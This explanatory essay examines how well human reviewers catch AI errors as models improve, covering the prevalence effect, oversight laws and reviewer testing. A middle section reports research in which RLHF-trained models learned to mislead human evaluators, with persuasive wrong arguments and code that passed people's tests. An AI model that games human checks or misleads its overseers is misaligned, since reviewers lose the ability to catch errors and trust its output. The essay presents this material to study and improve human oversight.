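Newer trials may have filled some of these gaps, but none seems to have filled them all at once by testing people months later, on a new subject and a newer model, while they were busy with something else. Part of that would be easy to do now. Researchers could train people on one current model's mistakes and test them the same afternoon on a mix of true and false answers from another, alongside an untrained group. If d' rose only for the model people had practised on, they would have learned mainly that model's habits.

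## What happens as models become more fluent and more accurate

A newer model's errors may be less obvious, involve harder material, and occur less often than those of the model people practiced on.

Suppose an editor judges 1,000 AI answers, of which 200 are false. Half of the false answers contain a visible flaw, such as a date that contradicts an earlier sentence, and she has learned to catch all of those. She guesses on answers without such a flaw, rejecting a fifth of them whether they are true or false. In total, she catches 120 false answers, or 60%, and misses 80.

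If a new model also makes 200 errors but none has a visible flaw, she catches 40 and misses 160, even though she remembers all her training. If it instead makes only 10 errors, half of them with visible flaws, she misses 4.

Fluency and accuracy don't always improve together. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often, on average, after researchers trained them to sound warmer.

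### Errors without visible signs

In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, most people who had come across a fabrication said they recognised it by the poor quality of the content. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when wrong answers become more convincing. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the model to produce answers the program rates highly. This rewards the model for seeming right, even when it is wrong.

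In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience could run tests on a program and had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Participants judged output from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

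| Share of wrong answers that people accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings from the same kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with ratings from general chatbot use | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly changed how often the model was right. In the first of these tests, the share of all answers that people misjudged rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance, so they had not just become more accepting. They didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers wrote slightly more tests after the training than before.

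The training removed some cues that had helped people spot wrong answers. Before it, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented statistics more believable. Its wrong programs had typically failed the first test a person wrote, but after the training some passed all of that person's tests. The researchers had rewarded the model for passing two simple tests per problem, and people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the model had in effect trained on the checks people would make.

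These results probably exaggerate what ordinary training does. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the model was given only the beginning of each story during training, which in about 87% of cases was not enough to work out the answer (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The program that scored its arguments was not given the story at all. Training therefore rewarded the model for being persuasive while giving it little chance to learn to answer correctly.

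When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the two question-answering set-ups and did not repeat the human judgements. They acknowledge that training on human approval can reward misleading answers.

The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that standard training makes models misleading. It is better evidence about readers, who caught far fewer wrong answers when those answers became more convincing, whatever the reason, even though they spent as long on them as before. Nobody seems to have repeated the part with human readers on a newer model. Sánchez notes that fluent, assured text may well worsen automation bias, but that none of the studies in the review tested this directly.

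### Fewer refusals and harder errors

When a model declines to answer, the reader has no fabrication to catch. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models from three families, released up to 2023, on arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. They sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Larger models trained to follow instructions were right more often than early ones, but they rarely avoided questions, and many of the answers that replaced avoidant responses were wrong. The early models' avoidant responses were often text that did not answer the question rather than an "I don't know", but readers could easily tell that they were not answers.

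In a second part of the study, people judged whether the models' responses were correct. They could recognise hard questions but often accepted wrong answers to them. Their checks looked safe to rely on only for easy additions and many of the anagrams, where they accepted few wrong answers. Both types of answer are easy to verify. With an anagram, for example, anyone can see whether the letters match.

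The models also kept making mistakes on easy questions. A reader who trusts a model with 50-digit sums may not expect it to get 3,913 plus 92 wrong.

Later evidence partly confirms this. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a manual check of the errors that leading models made on simple tests. Many of the apparent errors were faults in the tests, but almost every model still made some real mistakes on almost every test.

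*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found almost perfect scores on multiple-choice questions. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions that required combining probabilities or concerned unsettled science. On the hardest questions, models from different families gave the same wrong answers, so someone who checks such an answer with a second model may mistake a shared error for confirmation.

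Smaller errors are harder to catch too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They detected 55% of planted errors that were four points off, 41% of those three points off, and 29% of those two points off. If better models make smaller mistakes, readers will catch a smaller share of them even if their skill stays the same. The experts also didn't always act on the errors they detected. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

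Current models still differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know an answer. Zhou and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of wrong answers by the total of wrong and avoidant answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the same kind of measure in its AA-Omniscience test.

The firm calls this a "hallucination rate", but it is not the share of all answers that are false. In an invented example, one model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, guesses wrong on 60% of the other 50, and declines the rest. It gives 30 wrong answers out of 980, or 3%. Another model answers only 300 correctly, guesses wrong on 4% of the other 700, and declines the rest. It gives 28 wrong answers out of 328, or 8.5%. The second model guesses far less often, but its answers are more likely to be false, so a reader also needs to know a model's accuracy to decide how suspicious to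 be.

### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a visual search task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

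*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say nothing was there, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d') did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results, so the true shift could be smaller. Lapses of attention may also contribute, since *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) links missed rare targets to mind wandering.

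The editor's case shows what rare errors could mean for someone checking AI answers. The table gives the results for 1,000 answers.

| | Errors caught | Errors missed | True answers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of answers false | 120 | 80 | 160 |
| 1% false | 6 | 4 | 198 |
| 1% false, and she becomes more accepting | 3 | 7 | 52 |
| 1% false, and no error has a visible flaw | 2 | 8 | 198 |

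In the first two rows, she is assumed to catch 60% of false answers and wrongly reject 20% of true ones. In the third, she catches only 30% of false answers, but her d' stays at about 1.1, so she wrongly rejects only about 5% of true ones.

When the error rate falls from 20% to 1%, the checker misses between 4 and 8 errors instead of 80, so total harm can fall even if she checks less well. If she stopped checking, she would still miss only 10. But checking becomes less rewarding. At a 20% error rate, she raises about four false alarms for every three errors she catches. At 1%, with the same skill and the same suspicion, she raises 33 false alarms for every error she catches.

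Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people were told after each item whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks shift the other way and count more borderline cases as targets when real ones become rare.

Feedback may make a person who checks AI answers more likely to accept them. For example, if 1% of the answers are wrong and she looks up only the 204 she rejected, she could find that 198 of them were correct.

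Training can counter this, but mostly by making people more suspicious. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together. The only one that helped people catch more targets was giving them bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms.

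Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found similar results with people who looked for cancerous cells in images. A fifth of the images they labeled showed such cells, and people missed fewer of them when half of the practice images mixed into the work showed them than when only a fifth did.

Adding people doesn't necessarily help. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, people missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when one image in ten contained one. A majority vote among seven people missed an even larger share, because a vote magnifies whichever judgement is more common. Checking whenever any one person has doubts would catch more, but it would also produce more false alarms.

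### Whether rarity has the same effect on AI output

No experiment seems to have varied the share of false statements in AI text, say from 20% to 1%, and measured how the proportion people caught changed. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* comes fairly close. People compared pairs of faces with AI advice, and in some conditions few of the pairs were mismatched. They did much worse when the advice was wrong, but the researchers made mismatched faces rare, not the AI's mistakes.

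*Counting the Bandages* (2026) did vary the error rate, but the reviewer was an AI model that checked figures in AI-written drafts against company accounts. It checked more when it learned that errors were common. The paper cautions that this is not direct evidence about people.

The effect might also work differently in text. Someone who looks longer at an X-ray image may find a weapon because it is visible, but a reader has to open a source to discover that a date is false, however long they look at it.

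As models become more accurate, checking less can be sensible. In *Counting the Bandages*, a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking every draft in full saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. At a 1% error rate, it would save time only if each missed error wasted more than 45 hours.

People may also fail to notice that an AI system's error rate has changed. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally none.

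Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer. The accuracy of these initial classifications did not fall, so the AI's advice was leading them to abandon correct judgements. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

This counts against the idea that answering before seeing the AI's suggestion protects people from anchoring. By the last ten recordings, those who answered first did worse than the others (52% against 65%). Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, perhaps because of the 96% figure. But in the last block, the sounds no longer matched the accompanying images, which could itself have confused people.

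The AI in the trial got worse, whereas the usual worry is about AI that improves. But a new version of a model can be better overall and worse at the particular task someone uses it for, and these results suggest that many users would not notice the decline.

### When rare errors cost more

The fall from 80 missed errors to 4 assumes that people use the AI as much as before and that each error does the same harm. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development. If better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. The editor would miss 80 errors again if she handled 20 times as many answers at the lower error rate, or about 11 times as many if she had also become more accepting.

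Total harm would also be unchanged if each remaining error did 20 times as much damage. That could happen if people start using a more accurate model for prescriptions or contracts they would never have given to an earlier one. It could also happen if thousands of people receive the same wrong answer.

False alarms can introduce new errors. Suppose the editor rewrites every answer she rejects, and one in 20 of the true answers she rewrites becomes false. When 20% of the answers are false to begin with, she catches 120 errors and introduces 8. When only 1% are false, she catches 6 and introduces about 10, so the text would be better if she left it alone. The doctors and students in the heart study had a similar problem at the start, when they were 81% accurate with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

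*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people generally rely more on automation when it is more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. So with a very accurate model, people may more often trust it too little than too much.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show how overrating an AI could cancel out the benefit of improving it. In their mathematical model, a worker divides limited effort among projects, and an AI helps with each one. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a better AI always improves the total result, because the worker can safely spend less effort per project and take on more of them. If the worker overrates the AI, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes the total result worse. This happens because the worker contributes to the work as well as catching errors, and the AI does not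 replace everything they stop doing. The result follows from the model's assumptions, not from observations of people.

Paying people to stay alert also becomes more expensive as errors become rarer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that if pay depends only on whether the final answer is right, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI improves.

Suppose careful checking catches 60% of errors, and a checker wants an extra dollar per answer to do it. If 20% of answers are wrong, checking raises the chance of a correct final answer by 12 percentage points, so a bonus of about $8 for each correct final answer is enough to make checking worthwhile. If only 1% are wrong, checking raises that chance by 0.6 points and the bonus has to be about $167, so a checker still offered $8 would do better to accept every answer without checking.

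Rare errors are a problem for trainers too. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, built a large collection of false statements for testing AI fact-checkers. They planted the errors because natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label. People who design training courses face the same choice, and planted errors may teach readers to spot the habits of whoever planted them. The answer key also has to be more accurate than the model. If the model and the key are each wrong about 1% of the time, up to half of the answers marked as errors could be true.

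### Which skills are likely to last

Stylistic cues will probably stop working first. A reader who has learned to spot false answers by their clumsy writing or contradictions will have no cues left when a model's writing is good and consistent. She may even do worse than an untrained reader, because she takes good writing as a sign that an answer is true.

Programs that detect fabrications have a similar weakness. Qiu and colleagues found that training helped these programs recognise particular patterns of error, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to unfamiliar material. Newer models do not always make subtler errors, though. Kamali and colleagues note that in one experiment on AI-made faces, the newer image generator left more visible flaws than the older one.

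Lessons about where models go wrong should last longer, but some of them also become outdated. For example, a warning that Copilot invents column names is no longer useful once an assistant can open the data file. The advice to check numbers and dates may last longer. Qiu and colleagues found that models were especially likely to get these wrong, and Kalai and colleagues' explanation, that a model cannot work out a fact that follows no pattern, applies to new models as much as old ones.

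Subject knowledge does not depend on the model, but if the remaining errors concern obscure or difficult matters, fewer readers will know the relevant facts. In a fast-changing field, an expert may also reject a correct answer because her knowledge is out of date.

Checking claims against sources is the method most likely to keep working as models become more fluent and accurate. Nahar and colleagues gave people search results, which helped even those with no training.

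The experiment by Wen and colleagues is the main evidence against this optimism. Their readers had the source in front of them and still accepted up to 70% of wrong answers. The readers had three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, and the model sometimes quoted parts of it selectively. The programmers in the experiment could run the code, but wrong programs still passed their tests.

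Whether people catch a wrong answer seems to depend on whether it can pass their check. A faulty program can pass two simple tests, and a selective quotation can satisfy a hurried reader, but a wrong opening date for a bridge cannot match a reliable record. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actually being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

People may still lose a lasting skill, or never acquire it, if their model is so accurate that they have little reason to use the skill. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that people learn to judge for themselves by making checks, and that they make fewer checks with an assistant that has always been right. A novice who starts with an excellent model might therefore learn less than one who starts with a poor model, even if both see a correct explanation after every answer. The theory also predicts that people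 learn as much from a genuine check that someone else requires as from one prompted by their own doubts. A simulation supports the theory, but no experiment has tested it yet.

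## What the evidence implies for human oversight jobs

Many employers assign someone to check AI output, and some laws require them to. The rules mostly describe what this person must know or be free to do, and rarely specify how many errors they have to catch.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medical devices. Under Article 14, a company that provides one must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

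Making overseers aware that AI makes errors does not ensure that they catch them. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, urging people to be sceptical gave them little or no protection. Students whom Skitka's team taught about automation errors did better than others, but still followed more than 40% of the wrong directives.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. If each person missed 40% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 16%. But both see the same match from the same system, so they will probably make many of the same mistakes.

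None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 14 does not cover an editor who checks AI drafts about bridges.

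Article 4, on AI literacy, covers her employer and is already in force. It used to require companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July, they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lawmakers softened the duty to ease the burden on companies, especially small ones, not because of evidence about which courses work. The law firm White & Case advises companies to keep records of the measures they take. A company could apparently comply by running a course without testing whether its staff catch more errors afterwards.

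American lawyers have a more demanding duty, because it covers the documents they file as well as what they know. In *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings*, Robertson (2026), a federal magistrate judge, reminds people who appear before him that filing a document certifies a reasonable inquiry into its contents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's Supreme Court went further in May, requiring filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

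The duty has not stopped lawyers from filing fabrications. Charlotin's database, which had passed 500 cases by November 2025, listed 2,184 on 10 October 2026, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Lawyers accounted for about 40% of the American cases as of June.

Training didn't prevent one of these cases, in which a partner at a Delaware law firm filed a brief containing fictitious citations and invented quotations in January 2026. *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the judge's order, held that a lawyer cannot hand the duty to verify to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the partner chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. The partner left the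 citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without rechecking them.

The partner had to pay the court $2,500. The judge didn't penalise the firm, because of its policy and training, and she didn't order the partner to take a course, because he had already taken several and led the firm's training himself. The training therefore helped the firm avoid a penalty, although it hadn't prevented the errors in this brief. It may have prevented errors in other briefs, so one case can't show that it was useless.

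### Whether oversight rules can do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He reviewed 41 policies, compared the job they give people with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people are unable to do it. The promise of oversight then makes flawed systems seem legitimate, so agencies adopt algorithms they should have fixed or rejected, and they and their suppliers can avoid responsibility for the harm.

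Suppose a benefits office considers buying a program that refuses 10% of valid claims. Officials might reject it for that reason. If they instead buy it and hire a clerk to review each refusal, and the clerk catches a quarter of the mistakes, the office still refuses 7.5% of valid claims but can tell the public that a person approved every refusal.

Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it proposes. The public could then review that case through a democratic process.

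There are good reasons to keep the clerk, though. With a clerk, a quarter of the people the program wrongly refused get their money. A clerk can also hear an explanation that the program can't take into account, and a claimant who appeals has someone to question. In the Delaware case, the judge could order a named lawyer to explain how the errors got into his brief.

The case for a human check depends mainly on whether it adds to other safeguards or replaces them. Article 14 describes oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements, which include one on accuracy. If regulators enforce those requirements, the clerk is a second safeguard, but if they don't, Green's objection applies in full. His proposal allows the agency to keep a person in the job as long as it has tested whether that person catches errors.

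### How AI help can make an overseer less useful

A person can improve on an AI system only by being right when it is wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items relevant to AI safety. People judged, for example, whether a robot's plan was dangerous, whether a model was lying, or what the answer to a factual question was. At least three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

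Unaided groups were right on 62.5% of the items, and the AI model Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the group was right on 12.7% of all items, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so replacing all of Sonnet's answers with the group's would have slightly lowered accuracy. But somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

The 12.7% is the opportunity for human oversight, and it shrank when an AI helped people. In one version, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. In another, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows how often groups were right. Shi and colleagues report only changes for the middle column, but the levels can be calculated from their other figures.

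| | When the model was wrong | When the model was right | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| With possible answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| With the task split up by Gemini | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy changed little with the help, but the number of items on which the group could have corrected Sonnet fell from about 500 to about 280. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that drop. People also became more inclined to approve the robots' plans. Unaided groups recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for groups with the two kinds of help, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

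Showing people several answers didn't solve the problem. On the items about lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. The interface shuffled the answers and didn't identify Sonnet's top one, so people were probably swayed by a more convincing rationale for the wrong answer.

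We can't establish from this comparison that assistance caused the drop in useful corrections, because Shi et al. collected the unaided and assisted judgements in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. Only 11 people judged the robots' plans unaided. Shi et al. also chose tasks that are hard for models, so people would probably have fewer errors to correct in ordinary use. But the drop is believable, because Irons et al. and Jain et al. also found that people missed more of an AI's errors after seeing its explanation or verdict.

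Shi and colleagues also tested 260 set-ups for deciding automatically when to use the human answer. Even with the best rule for each set-up, the combined answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than those of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. So an organisation can't count on software to pick the right answer from the two. It has to design the job so that people notice the AI's errors and can do something about them.

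### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers might protect their independent opinion by recording it before seeing the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it, and the other evidence is mixed. Berger and colleagues found in pooled judgements that people who had already formed a view usually kept it, whether the AI was right or wrong. In the heart study by Schlicker and colleagues, people who classified each recording first did worse than the others by the end.

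Even so, an employer can use the first answers to detect when the AI is misleading people. Few participants in the heart study remarked on the AI's decline, but a supervisor with the correct diagnoses could have seen that their final answers got worse while their first answers did not. An employer could collect first answers on a random tenth of cases and look for the same pattern.

Asking reviewers to form their own view before consulting the AI works for a scan or a job application. It makes less sense for a summary of a 200-page contract, because a reviewer who has read the whole contract has already done much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

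A cheaper option is to show people the AI's evidence but hide its verdict. In the first round of the study by Jain and colleagues, this helped people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. The benefit was no longer detectable once the raters were more accurate to begin with. Hiding the verdict therefore seems fairly safe, but it may not help people who are already good at checking.

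### Planting known errors

Airport security staff practise detecting threats while they screen real luggage. Software occasionally inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. An employer could give people who review AI output the same kind of practice by mixing in false answers and revealing them after the reviewer has decided.

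This would give reviewers feedback that everyday work lacks, since they would find out about errors they had accepted. It would also make errors less rare, which helped people looking for cancerous cells in the study by Epping and colleagues.

Planted errors also let an employer estimate how many natural ones get through. Suppose 1,000 AI answers contain an unknown number of errors, and the employer adds 40 more. A reviewer catches 24 of the 40, or 60%, along with 6 natural errors. If natural errors are equally hard to catch, there were probably about 10, and the reviewer missed about 4. The estimate is rough because, with 40 planted errors, the catch rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. If the planted errors are cruder than the natural ones, the employer will also underestimate how many the reviewer missed.

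The best evidence that planting errors might change reviewers' behaviour comes from the simulated spacecraft study. Students who had seen the automated aid fail checked its advice more thoroughly, but practice with missed alarms did not help students reject wrong diagnoses. Likewise, if an employer plants only invented citations, reviewers may learn to check that each case exists but not whether the document describes it correctly. The planted errors should therefore include misreadings of real sources and omissions, and somebody has to update them when the AI system changes.

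Planting errors in live work is also risky. If a reviewer misses a false dose that the employer added to a patient's message, the software has to remove it before the message goes out. Biro and colleagues avoided this risk by giving doctors a simulated inbox, though people in a simulation may guess that they are being tested. No published trial seems to have planted fabrications in ordinary office work for several months and measured whether people caught more of the AI's own fabrications.

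### Testing the reviewers

A course certificate shows only that someone attended. To find out whether they can do the job, an employer has to test them on a mix of true and false answers and measure both their catch rate and their false alarm rate.

| | Errors caught | True answers wrongly rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 45 | 475 | about 1.3 |
| Reviewer B | 35 | 95 | about 1.8 |

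A would score higher than B on a test that counted only caught errors, because A catches 10 more. But A also wrongly rejects 380 more true answers, and B is better at telling true from false. If the job is to screen prescriptions and a pharmacist can quickly clear a false alarm, A may still be the better choice for now. If asked to reject answers more readily, B might catch as many errors as A with fewer false alarms.

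The test needs enough false answers to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. With 100 false answers, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The false answers also have to come from the system the reviewer will check. The employer should repeat the test after a major update, since nobody has shown that the skill carries over to a new model.

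It's also worth testing whether the reviewer improves on the AI alone. In one of the trials from Pakistan, the AI-trained doctors scored lower with the model's help than the model did alone. Even a reviewer with a respectable catch rate makes the final product worse if they replace too many correct answers with wrong ones. In that case, the employer might let the reviewer flag answers for someone else to investigate but not rewrite them.

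### Volume, time and authority

Reviewers need enough time to check claims against sources. At the pace of the people who researched sentences for Jain and colleagues, checking a report with 25 factual claims takes one to two hours, so a reviewer with six hours a day for checking can finish three to six reports. If a manager assigns 30 a day, the reviewer has 12 minutes for each, enough to check two to five claims.

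A manager who can't reduce the number of reports each reviewer handles should at least decide which claims the reviewer will check. Otherwise the reviewer will probably read every report quickly and judge it by how plausible it seems. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that even skilled professionals may accept plausible errors when they lack the time to evaluate them.

Extra time doesn't guarantee better checking. The Estonian students who spent longer on ChatGPT's solutions rejected more of both the right and the wrong ones, and Shi and colleagues found that much longer completion times didn't consistently bring higher accuracy. A limit on volume is therefore most useful if the employer also tells reviewers how to use the extra time, such as by opening the source behind each figure.

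The reviewer also needs the authority to reject an answer. Article 14 requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse the output, but an employer can undermine that authority without breaking the rule. If accepting an answer takes one click and rejecting it takes a 20-minute form, a reviewer with a daily quota will learn to accept. In signal detection terms, the employer has shifted the reviewer's cut-off for rejecting an answer, and a course on automation bias won't shift it back while the form and the quota remain. Ibrahim and colleagues add that an organisation that treats an AI system as authoritative may signal to staff that oversight is unnecessary.

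There is little direct evidence on how much authority improves catch rates. Holding people accountable for accuracy reduced commission errors in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, and payment with feedback helped the puzzle-solvers in Shaw and Nave's study. But it is only fair to hold people accountable if they have the means to check. The Delaware judge's order is a useful model. It required the partner to explain what instructions the paralegal had received, which tools the firm had used for verification, whether lawyers had read the cited text, and whether the paralegal's corrections had made it into the final brief. An employer should be able to answer questions like these about any checking job before something goes wrong.

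### Moving the check from people to machines

In some kinds of work, people don't have to catch errors themselves because a computer can check the work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it.

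An invented step can't pass a proof-checking program, however plausible it looks and whether a person or an AI wrote it. People still have to confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, because the program would also accept a valid proof of something else. They can do that by reading the statement and its definitions, which is far less work than reading the proof.

A program can't prove most factual claims the way it can prove a mathematical statement, which follows from definitions and rules precise enough for the program to apply. The date a bridge opened depends on past events, so a program can compare it with a record but can't prove that the record is right. Many claims, such as an explanation of why a company lost customers, have no record to compare them with.

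Legal citations fall between the two. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes five faults. A database lookup can find cases that don't exist and citations that lead to a different case than the one named. Finding wrong page references, misquotations and misrepresented rulings requires the text of the decision. A program can search the text for an exact quotation, but deciding whether a ruling supports an argument takes interpretation.

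The Delaware firm's first correction removed the quotation marks from the invented passages but kept the inaccurate accounts of the cases. One account cited a real decision for a principle about the financial interests of company directors and other fiduciaries, though the decision was about using corporate funds for personal benefit. A text search could have exposed the false quotations, but someone had to read the decision to find this error.

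Even a simple lookup can fail if the database contains fabricated cases. In June 2023, a New York judge attached a fabricated case to his ruling as a warning to others. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, initially included the full text of the fake case and added links to its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. They removed the text within days.

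An AI research tool isn't equivalent to a proof checker either. The library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. A law firm would do better to have an ordinary program look up every citation and search for every quotation, so the lawyer who signs the brief has more time to read the cases.
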